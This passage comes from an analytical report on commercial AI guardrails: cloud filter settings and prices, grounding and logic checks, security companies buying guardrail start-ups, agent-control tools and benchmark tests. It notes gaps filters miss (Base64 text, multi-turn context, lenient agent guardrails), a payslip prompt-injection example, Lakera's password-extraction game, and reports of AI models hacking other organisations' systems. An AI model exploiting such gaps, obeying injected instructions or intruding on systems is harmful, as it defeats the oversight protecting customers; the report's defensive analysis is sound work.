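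Microsoft publishes a definition and an example for each severity level. In one example of low-severity self-harm content, a person who is thinking about self-harm after a friend's suicide asks for advice. Azure's default setting, medium, lets this message through. If the bank chose the strictest setting because it sounded more careful, the filter would block the message, and a customer in distress would get a stock refusal.

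Azure's severity definitions also overlap. Texts about violence in a historical context count as safe, but historical references to genocide that don't endorse it count as medium, which Azure blocks by default. The default filter could block a museum assistant's answers about genocide, depending on which definition the classifier follows.

Microsoft trained and tested its classifiers for the four categories in eight languages, including English, German and Chinese but not Hindi, Arabic or Korean. It warns that quality may vary in others. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a "Standard" tier that handles misspellings better and supports up to 60 languages, though that number does not show how well the filter works in each.

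### Who may switch a filter off

On Azure, any customer may raise or lower the severity threshold. Turning a harm filter off requires approval, and Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* noted in December 2025 that customers without an account team could not get one at that time.

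Azure customers also need approval to run the harm filters without blocking anything, even though such a trial run is the best way to find false alarms. Google recommends starting in a mode that only logs violations, similar to Amazon's detect mode. To get the same information, a bank on Azure without approval would have to send a copy of its traffic to the separate Content Safety service.

On Microsoft's support forum, one customer complained that Azure had blocked a prompt even after the customer's staff removed everything that could be misconstrued, and said it expected its ordinary work to involve sensitive content. In May 2026, another user replied that Microsoft had rejected their own application for modified guardrails. Two posts don't show how often Microsoft refuses, but they illustrate the difficulty for firms whose legitimate work resembles a violation, which the bank's fraud investigators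 could also face.

Azure's filtering rules depend on how the customer rents the model. For models from Azure's wider catalogue rented through what Microsoft calls serverless deployments, the filter is on by default, but the customer can switch it off, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*.

A customer can also remove protection by accident. According to Microsoft, a guardrail that a developer assigns to an agent on Azure completely replaces the one on the agent's underlying model. If the bank has a strict violence filter on its model and a developer gives the mortgage agent a guardrail with a lenient one, the lenient filter applies. If the new guardrail has no controls for calls to other software, nothing checks those calls.

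Amazon's filtering is off by default. A Bedrock guardrail takes effect only after the bank builds it and names it in its calls to the model, so a developer who leaves out the name gets unfiltered answers. With Google's Model Armor, the bank sets up a template of filters and thresholds. Google also offers "floor settings", minimum requirements that every template in a project must meet, and Microsoft lets a firm impose minimum controls across all its deployments. A large bank would want such minimums because dozens of teams may be building assistants, and some will forget to set up the filters.

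Model Armor inspects each message and answer separately, with no record of the conversation, and this limit matters more than its settings. A bank's customer might write that his former wife banks there too, then that she has moved and won't tell him where, and then ask how to see which cash machines a joint cardholder uses. The last question looks routine on its own. Model Armor also doesn't decode formats such as Base64, which represents text as strings of letters and digits that a language model may be able to read.

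### Topics, words, personal data and copied text

None of the harm categories covers a bank's chatbot recommending a rival's mortgage, but Amazon's denied topics do. Google's documentation includes the example of a support bot that refuses to compare its company's product with a competitor's. Azure has custom categories for such rules, but they are not part of the guardrails it attaches to models. According to Microsoft, the bank would have to call the Content Safety service directly to use them.

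Word lists are the cheapest check, and Amazon doesn't charge for them. Azure has a ready-made profanity list that customers can add, but its default filters for text models don't include the list, so they might well have missed the DPD chatbot's swearing.

The filters for personal data differ in what they examine, what they detect and whether they can mask it. Amazon's can mask data in both messages and answers. Azure's was in preview (Microsoft's term for features it has not fully released) in June 2026. It is off by default and examines only answers, so a card number that a customer types would still reach the model. Model Armor's basic mode can detect, but not mask, six types of data: credit card numbers, financial account numbers, two American identification numbers and two kinds of login secret for Google's cloud. A British bank that wanted to hide National Insurance numbers would need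 the advanced mode, in which customers write their own detection rules.

Filters can also block personal data that a firm needs. Rehman (2025) reported on Microsoft's forum that customer-service bots could not process valid customer information. A Microsoft moderator blamed the default filters, saying they can block legitimate text that contains personal data, and suggested a custom filter. This explanation is puzzling, since the personal-data filter is off by default and the four harm categories don't cover names or addresses. Perhaps one of the harm classifiers flagged something in the text. The customer can't easily find out, because Microsoft runs the classifier.

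Azure's check for copied material looks for known texts, such as song lyrics, and for code that matches public sources. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends customers against some copyright claims, but in certain uses customers must keep some of its filters on to be covered. The commitment therefore links the two meanings of "commercially safe" AI, legal protection for the buyer and filtered output.

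### One wrong fee, checked twice

Both Amazon and Microsoft sell grounding checks, which compare an answer with the document it should be based on. Google's *Model Armor overview* lists no such filter. Microsoft's version entered preview in March 2024, according to *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. It was still in preview in June 2026 and did not yet work for agents.

Suppose the bank's fee page reads: "Accounts opened before 2025 are free. Newer accounts cost £5 a month, but we waive the fee in any month when you pay in £1,500 or more." A customer writes that he opened his account in March 2025 and pays in £2,000 every month, and he asks what his fee is. The assistant drafts: "Your account costs £5 a month." This is false, because he qualifies for the waiver.

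Amazon's grounding check uses the fee page and the question to test whether the page supports the draft and whether the draft is relevant to the question. The draft is clearly relevant, but it is harder to tell whether the page supports it. The page contains almost the same words, and only someone who applies the waiver to this customer will see the mistake. A good classifier may flag it, but a weaker one may pass the draft because the wording is so close. Either would probably flag "Your account costs £7 a month", since £7 appears nowhere on the page.

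Amazon's automated reasoning checks work differently. They entered preview on 3 December 2024. The service translates a written policy into rules of formal logic and then tests answers against those rules. For the fee page, the rules would look like this:

| If the account dates from | and the customer pays in | then the monthly fee is |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Any amount | £0 |
| 2025 or later | £1,500 or more | £0 |
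| 2025 or later | Less than £1,500 | £5 |

The check then has two steps:

1. Software translates the exchange into the same terms. The account dates from 2025, the customer pays in £2,000, and the draft claims that the fee is £5.
2. A logic program tests the claim against the rules. With these facts, the rules give a fee of £0, which contradicts the claim, so the draft fails.

The bank also learns which rule the draft broke. It can send that rule to the model and ask for a new version, much as Guardrails AI does when a draft fails validation.

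If the customer hadn't said how much he pays in, the rules would neither prove nor contradict the draft, because his fee could be £0 or £5. The assistant should then ask him the amount or state the condition in its answer. A grounding check would probably pass "£5 a month" without the condition in this case too.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* says these checks "deliver provably truthful responses", which claims too much because the proof covers only the logic. If the software drops the waiver when it translates the fee page, the check will confirm the wrong fee. The same thing happens if it mistakes the £2,000 the customer pays in for his balance and treats his payments as zero. An outdated fee page would also produce provable but wrong answers. An employee who knows the fees should therefore read the translated rules, though this is much harder for forty pages of mortgage conditions than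 for a three-line table.

The method still has the advantage that an algorithm can always decide whether a fee fits these three rules, so the rules meet Amer and colleagues' condition for a guard without errors. The remaining errors come from translating ordinary language, and people can check the translation for them.

Amazon has claimed that the checks are 99% accurate within the scope of the policy. Tech Jacks Solutions' *How to Use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) attributes the figure to an AWS blog post of August 2025. A single accuracy figure does not show how many false answers pass and how many correct ones fail. If the bank had 50,000 exchanges a month about fees and 1% of the verdicts were wrong, it would get 500 wrong verdicts a month, without knowing how many were of each kind.

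### What a million exchanges cost

The monthly bill for a check is:

monthly cost = exchanges × checks per exchange × billing units per check × price per unit

Amazon charges for its content filters by the unit, a block of up to 1,000 characters. In the chatbot example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, a customer's message has 200 characters and the answer has 1,500, so checking both takes three units. At the price listed on 6 August 2026, $0.15 per 1,000 units, the filters would cost the bank $450 a month for 1,000,000 exchanges.

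The next table does the same for the other checks, at prices from the same date. The cost of the grounding check includes an assumed source text of 3,000 characters, because Amazon charges for the source, question and answer together.

| Bedrock check | Units per exchange | Price per 1,000 units | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | 3 | $0.15 | $450 |
| Denied topics | 3 | $0.15 | $450 |
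| Personal data | 3 | $0.10 | $300 |
| Grounding | 5 | $0.10 | $500 |
| Automated reasoning, one policy | 3 | $0.17 | $510 |
| Word filters | Any number | Free | $0 |
| Total | | | $2,210 |

The bank could cut the total to about $1,250 by running the grounding and reasoning checks only on the 50,000 exchanges about fees. Keeping answers under 1,000 characters would cut the cost of the content filters by a third. If the bank attached a 20,000-character document to every exchange, the grounding check alone would cost $2,200. Prices also vary by region. AWS's European price list gave about €0.26 per 1,000 units for content filters in July 2026, which comes to €776 a month for the bank.

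Microsoft also bills in blocks of 1,000 characters, according to its *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*. Turbo360, which publishes a guide to Azure costs, put the rate at $0.38 per 1,000 blocks on 3 August 2026. At that rate, checking the text of every message and answer once would cost the bank $1,140 a month if it called the service directly.

On 29 August 2026, Google Cloud listed Model Armor at $0.10 per million tokens, after two million free tokens a month. At about four characters per token, the bank's exchanges come to 425 million tokens, which would cost $42. Google charges based on the amount of text, not the number of filters, so the price gap with Amazon widens with each filter the bank adds.

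The amount the bank pays for the model itself depends mostly on which model it rents. Suppose each exchange uses 1,000 tokens of input, including the bank's instructions and the source text, and 375 tokens of output. The last two rows of the table show two ways to run an open classifier on AWS. One is to rent OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-safeguard by the token, with a 400-token policy in each check and 100 tokens of reasoning before each verdict. The other is to import a classifier with eight billion parameters and keep one copy available all month.

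| Item | Date of price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model in that family | 6 August 2026 | $715 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 August 2026 | $7,150 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 August 2026 | $17,875 |
| All the Bedrock checks above | 6 August 2026 | $2,210 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, one text check | 3 August 2026 | $1,140 |
| Model Armor | 29 August 2026 | $42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, rented by the token | 6 August 2026 | $129 |
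| Imported classifier, available all month | 6 August 2026 | $4,944 |

Amazon's full set of checks would cost three times as much as the cheapest model, but would add about 12% to the cost of using Sol. These figures assume that the models write no hidden reasoning. Hidden reasoning would raise the model bills and make the filters cheaper relative to the model.

The imported classifier is expensive because it is idle most of the time. An eight-billion-parameter classifier can run a million checks in only a few hours, but customers write at all hours and the bank can't save their messages for a single batch. AWS bills in five-minute periods, and at an average of about 23 exchanges a minute, almost every period would include at least one exchange. AWS's example uses a higher price per minute, which would raise the monthly cost to about $6,800. A bank with eleven million exchanges a month would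 pay about as much for Amazon's content filters as for the imported classifier, if one copy of the classifier could handle that volume.

Renting gpt-oss-safeguard by the token costs less than a third as much as Amazon's content filters and lets the bank write its own policy. But if maintaining that policy took an employee one day a month, the employee's time would cost more than the $321 saved.

### What happens when the filter comes with the model

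Cloud providers have made their filters steadily harder to undercut. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced the current rates for content filters and denied topics. The percentage cuts imply earlier prices of $0.75 and $1 per 1,000 units, respectively. At those prices, the bank would have paid $5,250 a month for the two checks instead of $900.

Bundling goes further, because customers get the filter at no extra charge or without choosing it. Google includes Model Armor in subscriptions to Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for companies. Subscribers to Security Command Center, Google's security product, get three billion tokens of filtering a month, seven times what the bank needs. In May 2026 Google also began to switch on the free version of Security Command Center automatically for eligible customers, according to Google Cloud's *Raising the security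 baseline*. The free version detects when a firm uses Gemini models without protection, and presumably many firms will respond by turning on the filter Google sells.

Most Azure customers probably keep the default filter settings. Griffin expected most advertisers to leave platforms' suitability settings alone, and this seems even more likely for firms that rent a model, because they mainly want it to work and Microsoft restricts who may turn the filters off. This is an inference, as there is no good public count of how many Azure customers change their thresholds. If it is right, "medium severity in four categories" is the closest thing the industry has to a common standard for chatbots, although no industry body like GARM ever agreed on it.

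Many firms are better off with a default filter. It blocks the worst material even for small companies that would never have bought a filter. But the default mostly blocks harmful content and does little to protect the brand. Azure's grounding check is off by default, so Azure's default filter would not have caught a mistake like Air Canada's. Firms on the same default also share its mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags a phrase in some dialect, all of them will turn away customers who use it, and a wording that gets past the filter at one firm will probably work at the others.

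Independent sellers can't sustain a business on ordinary harm filters. ZeroDrift charges one cent per check, about 33 times what Amazon charges to run its content filters on a 1,500-character answer. A buyer might pay that for rules that lawyers helped write and a record of every decision, but not for another hate-speech classifier. Working with any model no longer sets independent sellers apart either, because Amazon and Google both let customers use their filters on other companies' models.

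Start-ups have more room to compete where the bundled products are weak. They could build filters that decode disguised text or that follow a whole conversation, whereas Model Armor inspects one message at a time. Or they could specialise in agents, for which several of Microsoft's checks were unavailable or in preview in June 2026. These are mostly problems of security rather than tone, which helps explain why security companies became the main buyers of guardrail start-ups. A start-up could also try to sell a more accurate filter, but customers would need a way to verify that, and they can't do so from the providers' own claims.

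## Security companies buy the guardrail start-ups, 2024 to 2026

In the 18 months to autumn 2025, eight large companies, most of them sellers of security software, each bought a start-up that protects firms' AI systems. Forrester put the total price at more than $2 billion. The buyers mainly wanted to stop attackers and data leaks, and few mentioned keeping chatbots polite.

### From rude answers to stolen data

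The guardrails of 2022 and 2023 mostly dealt with the content of a model's output. OpenAI's moderation endpoint checked for hate and sexual content, and NVIDIA suggested using its toolkit to keep a model from discussing politics. The emphasis had changed by September 2025, when the Israeli security company Check Point announced that it would buy the start-up Lakera. Check Point said that Lakera's product guards against "prompt attacks, data leakage, and content violations", with content last. None of the purposes that Forrester gives for the eight purchases mentions offensive answers or brands.

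Some of the start-ups had probably never made content filters their main business. According to Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m*, two former Microsoft employees founded Zenity well before the generative AI boom of 2022, and the American network and security company F5 agreed to buy it in December 2026. The move towards security is therefore partly due to which start-ups the buyers chose.

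Security also offered start-ups better prospects than ordinary harm filters, which the cloud providers were selling cheaply. Security failures cause larger losses, and the customer usually has a department for preventing them. If the invented bank's assistant is rude, the bank apologises and gets some bad press, but if a payslip with hidden instructions makes the assistant send out account numbers, customers may lose money and regulators will want an explanation.

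Older security products do little to prevent this because, as Forrester points out, they don't detect prompt injection. A firewall can check where a message came from and whether it contains known malicious code, but those checks don't catch an instruction like "email her account number to this address", which is an ordinary English sentence.

Agents make the problem worse because they can act on such a sentence. Virtue AI (2026), which sells guardrails, says the risk includes what models and agents do as well as what they say. F5 cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026 in which 47% of organisations reported a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. F5 sells products meant to prevent such incidents, and the term could cover anything from a serious theft to an agent opening the wrong file, so the figure is weak evidence of how much harm agents do. Better evidence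 came from AI developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* links the demand for stronger guardrails to reports that several of Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems during 2026.

### Lakera and its password game

AI specialists who had worked at Google and Meta founded Lakera, which had offices in Zurich and San Francisco. It sold two main products. Lakera Red attacks a firm's AI system before launch to find weaknesses. Lakera Guard checks the model's inputs and outputs after launch, including the documents it retrieves and the data it receives from other software.

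Lakera also ran Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a secret password. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* describes it as an adversarial AI network that has generated over 80 million attack patterns. Lakera used the patterns to train its defences, according to SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera*.

OpenAI struggled to find enough violations in ordinary traffic. Lakera's game solves this problem because nearly everyone who plays it is attacking the chatbot to steal a password. The players write the examples without pay, and successful attacks are easy to identify because the password appears in the chatbot's answer. When Lakera strengthens the defence, players look for a way around it, and their attempts supply the next round of training data.

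But Gandalf produces few examples of ordinary conversation. A classifier trained mostly on the game could learn to treat any mention of a password as an attack, and "I forgot my password" must be one of the most common messages a bank receives. Lakera would have needed harmless examples from elsewhere. Players also type their attacks directly into the chat, while the attack in the payslip arrives inside a document. And the 80 million patterns may contain far fewer distinct ideas, since many players probably began by telling the chatbot to ignore its instructions.

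Check Point did not disclose the price when it announced the deal. SecurityWeek put it at a reported $300 million, and Forrester used about the same figure. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Check Point said it had completed the purchase for "approximately $190 million net cash consideration". Both figures could be right, because a net cash figure normally leaves out cash that the start-up already held and would not include any payment in shares.

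After buying Lakera, Check Point announced in February 2026 that it had also bought Cyata, which makes tools for controlling AI agents, and two companies in other parts of security. SecurityWeek cited a press report that the three cost about $150 million together and that one of the other two cost $85 million, which would put Cyata's price at no more than about $65 million.

### Eight deals and their prices

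The table gives Forrester's prices, with its descriptions of purpose shortened.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price | Estimate? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | No | Launch a suite for AI security |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Yes | Validate AI models |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Yes | Add AI governance to a network security service |
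| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Yes | Add guardrails for language models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | No | Detect attacks on AI and respond to them |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Yes | Monitor the use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | No | Add defences at the point where the model runs |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Yes | Extend risk management to AI systems |

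These prices total $2.55 billion to $2.6 billion, about a quarter more than the "upwards of $2.0 billion" in Forrester's text. More than half of that total comes from estimated prices.

The prices that Forrester doesn't mark as estimates are also uncertain. Zacks, an investment research firm, gives $700 million for Protect AI. F5 announced a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI, but *F5 kauft Zenity für rund 700 Mio. Dollar und setzt auf KI-Agenten-Sicherheit*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck, gives $145.2 million. The total for all the deals is about $2.4 billion using the lowest available figure for each and about $2.65 billion using the highest.

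Only part of this spending went to guardrails in the sense of checks that run while customers use the model. Protect AI also scans models for flaws, for example, and Cisco wanted Robust Intelligence for its model testing. Lakera and CalypsoAI, the two entries that most clearly describe guardrails, account for less than a fifth of the total.

### Why the buyers bought and the start-ups sold

According to Forrester, the buyers wanted skilled researchers, products they could sell quickly and start-ups that already had some large customers. Above all, no buyer wanted to be the only major security company with nothing to offer for AI.

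If that is right, the prices are poor evidence that the products work or that many customers had asked for them. Rivals afraid of being left out will pay a lot for a small business. F5 expected CalypsoAI to make no material difference to its revenue.

A large security company can also sell the product more easily. If a bank already uses Palo Alto Networks' firewalls, it can add an AI filter to a contract that its lawyers and security team have approved. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Acquisitions, One Stack* points out that an independent start-up has to win that approval from scratch, then compete with the larger company's sales team at every renewal.

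In explaining why the start-ups sold, Forrester emphasises politics and budgets. Many countries want software companies to meet local rules on where data and staff are located, which a small start-up can't do everywhere at once, and security chiefs were short of money. Both were probably real difficulties, but a good price is a simpler explanation. SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025) reports that CalypsoAI had raised $43.2 million before it sold for $180 million. Globes reports that the investment fund Vertex stands to make 20 to 30 times what it invested in Zenity's first funding round in 2021.

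The acquisitions leave customers with fewer suppliers, though not immediately. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 and planned to add the start-up's technology to its Prisma AIRS suite, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). Forrester advises customers to ask which features already work, which are only planned, and whether the AI products will cost extra.

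They should also retest the filter after the sale, because a new owner may retrain it or merge it with another one.

### The deals of 2026

The acquisitions continued in 2026, but the products were different. Most of those listed below test AI systems before launch, or monitor and restrict agents that are already running.

| Date | Buyer | Company | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Tests of AI applications before launch |
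| 19 May | Check Point | Deepchecks | Evaluation of models before launch |
| 27 May | Snowflake | Natoma | Control over what agents do with a firm's data |
| 29 May | Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Inspection of agents' traffic as they run |
| August | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Security, governance and compliance for firms building AI software |
| 13 October | Anthropic | Opaque Systems | Hardware protection for sensitive data that AI processes |
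| 3 November | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Monitoring and records of agents' behaviour |
| 3 November | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Simulated attacks on models and agents |
| 3 December | F5 | Zenity | Control of agents' permissions and actions |

The details of the May deals come only from the companies' announcements, which gave no prices. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, noted that nobody had published an independent evaluation of the combined products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) likewise describes what Anaconda hopes to add to its platform.

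OpenAI's purchase stands out because OpenAI makes the models that Promptfoo tests. Promptfoo began in 2024 as free software. A developer lists test messages and expected results, and the software runs the messages against one or more models and reports which tests fail. A bank, for example, could write 500 attacks and repeat them whenever it changed its model or its filter. OpenAI says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use the product, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*.

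OpenAI did not disclose the price of Promptfoo, but investors had valued the company at about $85.5 million in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). Developers use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google, so OpenAI would own a tool that tests its models against its competitors'. OpenAI plans to keep supporting the open-source tools, which reduces the risk of biased comparisons because anyone can read the code and write their own tests.

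Security companies that sell both tests and filters have a similar conflict of interest, because they benefit when their tests find weaknesses that their filters can fix. CrowdStrike, for example, plans to use Dreadnode's results to recommend settings for its protective product, Falcon Guardian. This is convenient, but the bank would be wise to have somebody else test the filter.

CrowdStrike did not disclose prices either. The Wall Street Journal reported about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode, according to Exame's *CrowdStrike mira segurança da IA com compra de startups* (2026). CrowdStrike expected to complete both purchases by the end of January 2027. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent", according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. The comparison is apt because a flight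 recorder helps investigators after a crash but does not prevent that crash.

Reports of Zenity's price differ by $200 million, probably because they count the same deal differently. F5 put the price at about $700 million, while Globes reported $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. According to AktienCheck, the $700 million excludes Zenity's cash and debts. Zenity had raised $125 million four months earlier, so F5 may be paying extra for cash Zenity still holds. dpa-AFX's *F5 To Acquire Zenity For Around $700 Mln; Raises FY27 Revenue Outlook* (2026) reports that F5 will also give employees shares to persuade them to stay, which could explain the rest of the difference.

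Even at $700 million, Zenity costs more than any start-up in Forrester's table, and Fiddler costs more than Lakera did on either estimate. These few, mostly unconfirmed prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that buyers now value control of agents more than filters for chatbots.

### Checking what an agent may do

A text filter needs only the text and a policy, but a product like Zenity's also needs information about which agents a firm has, what they can access and what they are for. According to Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, the software first finds the agents on the firm's network and records their settings, the tools they can use and the data they process. It then looks for permissions that are too broad, such as write access to a database that an agent only needs to read.

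Once the agents are running, Zenity checks each action against the firm's rules. It blocks an action that breaks a rule or, if the violation is serious enough, shuts down the agent. It also records the steps that led to the violation and the user session that started the agent, so an administrator can find out what went wrong.

If the bank had an agent that read customers' records and answered questions about their mortgages, checks on words, permissions and behaviour would catch different mistakes.

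| What the agent does | Words | Permissions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Northbank's cheaper mortgage | Can catch it | No effect | Probably no effect |
| Tries to change an address when its job is only to read it | May have no text to judge | Prevent it, if the bank has removed the permission | Can flag it |
| Opens 4,000 customers' records to answer one question | Find only a polite answer | Allow it, because the agent may read records | Can flag it as unusual |
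| Claims to have waived a fee | Can catch it | No effect | Probably no effect |

The permission check is the most reliable of these because it needs no judgement about language. If the agent has no permission to change addresses, it can't change one, however cleverly an attacker words the request. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can enforce this kind of limit exactly.

Permissions can't stop the agent from opening the 4,000 records, because it is allowed to open each one. F5's chief executive, François Locoh-Donou, said that "having permission is not the same as having the right intent". F5 uses "intent" to mean the job an agent is supposed to do. Zenity learns what that job is partly from how the agent behaves, then looks for departures from it.

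Setting a threshold is difficult here too, because an agent compiling a legitimate report for a regulator may also open 4,000 records. Blocking the agent makes the report late, while an alert only helps if somebody reads it before the data has gone. Software that learns from behaviour may also fail to flag an agent that has had the wrong instructions since its first day, because the agent's behaviour can look normal.

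CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" in November alongside its two purchases. The product could do less at the time than its name suggests. According to Exame, the available version let security staff cut agents off from their models through connected gateways, which are programs that pass requests from a firm's agents to the models. An agent that reached its model another way would presumably have kept running. CrowdStrike planned to add the ability to stop programs on computers and in the cloud later.

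A product that checks only permissions and actions would not have helped Air Canada or DPD, because their chatbots caused trouble only through what they wrote. A firm that replaces its old filter with an agent security suite should make sure that the suite also checks the chatbot's answers.

### Turning a written policy into checks

Two products launched in 2026 can turn a firm's existing policy documents into guardrails. Virtue AI announced PolicyGuard in April. The customer uploads a PDF or writes a few lines, and the software turns them into checks that can cover an agent's calls to other programs as well as its text. ZeroDrift released Guard for Agents in September, which imports documents from services such as Notion and Google Drive. Gillin reports that a small language model picks out the rules, and the customer can inspect them and decide which to enforce. ZeroDrift checks only outgoing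 messages, so it would not stop an agent from opening 4,000 records.

Firms usually write such documents for employees, who know a lot that a classifier doesn't. Suppose the bank uploads its staff handbook:

| Handbook | Rule the software might extract | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Staff must not recommend particular investments." | Flag answers that recommend a particular investment | Little |
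| "Branch managers may waive the monthly fee once a year." | Allow one waiver per customer per year | Only managers have this power, not the assistant |
| "Always treat customers fairly." | Flag unfair answers | The handbook doesn't explain which answers are unfair |

The second rule is dangerous because it would let the assistant make the promises the bank wants to prevent. An employee who knows the policy has to read the extracted rules, as with Amazon's automated reasoning checks. Virtue AI advertises that customers can define policies without relying on engineers. That may well be true, but they will still need someone from compliance.

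PolicyGuard also lets customers combine their own rules with more than 30 ready-made sets, including the EU's data protection law and the MLCommons list. Rules from different sets can conflict. For example, MLCommons' rule on financial advice conflicts with the bank's own, so the bank should find out which one takes precedence before switching both on.

### What the sellers earn

The price paid for a guardrail start-up reflects the buyer's hopes for the business. Customers' spending on guardrails is harder to establish, because the large security companies can report that revenue together with their other sales.

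F5's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American regulators, does not show AI security revenue separately. It gives revenue of $822 million for the last three months of 2025, broken down by products and services, region, and large customers. It also splits product revenue into systems and software. AI security revenue could fall into several of these categories.

F5 has forecast about $20 million in revenue from Zenity in its 2027 financial year, which ends in September. F5 plans to complete the deal between January and March, so the $20 million covers six to nine months. That comes to between $27 million and $40 million a year, and F5 is paying roughly 18 to 26 times that annual revenue for the start-up. The price makes sense only if Zenity grows quickly. F5 expects Zenity to add at least one percentage point to F5's growth in each of the following two years, or about $33 million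 a year at F5's revenue in late 2025.

F5 also expects the investment to reduce its profit margins, and it cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the year by 4.1%. It does not expect margins to start growing again until its 2029 financial year.

Other companies offer less informative numbers. Zacks reported that Palo Alto Networks had an "eight-figure pipeline" for Prisma AIRS within weeks of launch. That means at least $10 million in possible sales, but a pipeline includes customers who have not signed and may never sign.

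Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on what they count. Checking the bank's exchanges is free with OpenAI's moderation endpoint but costs $10,000 a month with ZeroDrift, so the bank would add between nothing and $120,000 a year to the total, depending on its supplier. If the filter came as part of a $500,000 security contract, an analyst could count the whole contract, a share of it or none.

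Acquisition totals have the same problem as market forecasts, which are of little use unless they list the products they cover. On 15 October 2026, the email security company Proofpoint agreed to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion. Infosecurity Magazine calls Varonis an AI security specialist, and adding the deal to Forrester's eight would more than triple their total. But the deal also covers access controls and data loss prevention, which firms needed long before chatbots. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) counted 37 cybersecurity deals in October alone, and someone who wanted a large total for AI security could find a reason to include many of them.

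It is even less certain how much of this spending protects brands. Amazon charges separately for each kind of check, so a rough estimate is possible from its prices. If the invented bank bought every paid check, about two thirds of its monthly bill ($1,460 of $2,210) would go on denied topics, grounding and automated reasoning, which mostly keep the assistant from discussing the wrong subjects or making false promises. But a real bank might not buy every check, and these checks also protect customers from bad information. Even a rough estimate isn't possible for security suites that sell all their checks under one licence.

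## What independent tests of guardrails found, 2024 to 2026

Most buyers see the seller's accuracy figures before any others. When Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, it advertised detection rates above 98% and false positives below 0.5% for the start-up's product. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* repeated both figures as something the product "has been shown" to deliver, without citing a test in that sentence. Researchers who tested the product independently got much worse results, especially for false positives. But even at the advertised rates, the invented bank would have a lot of work to do.

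### What 98% and 0.5% would mean for the bank

If the product achieved these rates on the bank's customer messages, each month it would catch 980 of the 1,000 messages that break the policy and flag 4,995 of the 999,000 acceptable ones.

precision = 980 ÷ (980 + 4,995) = 16%

About five in six flagged messages would be acceptable. Reviewing every flag for 30 seconds would take an employee about 50 hours a month. To raise precision to 50% without missing more violations, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

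A rate of 0.5% also sounds lower than it would feel to customers, because one conversation involves many checks. If a customer has ten exchanges with the assistant and the filter checks each message and each answer, that makes twenty checks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an acceptable conversation is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ = 9.5%

The bank's million exchanges would make 100,000 such conversations, so the filter would wrongly interrupt about 9,500 of them a month. Errors are probably not independent in practice. A customer whose surname resembles an insult may trigger the filter every time he types it. The false alarms would then affect fewer conversations, but the affected customers might be unable to use the assistant at all.

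### Two tests from CeSIA

The French AI safety centre CeSIA has been involved in two comparisons of filters with general language models. The earlier one, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), tested five filters on the market in January and February 2025. It also tested six general models with a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign.

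The test set had 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful requests, plus more than 5,000 disguised versions. Half of the BELLS score in the last column is for avoiding false alarms, a quarter is for catching plain harmful requests, and a quarter is for catching disguised ones.

| System | Type | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General model | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
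| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 78.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo, with GPT-3.5 as the judge | Filter | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | Filter | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Filter | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Filter | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Filter | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main table appears to have the headings of its two detection columns the wrong way round. The figures above follow its separate results for each category of harm.)

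All six general models scored higher than all five filters. Mariaccia and colleagues called this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, after an observation in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

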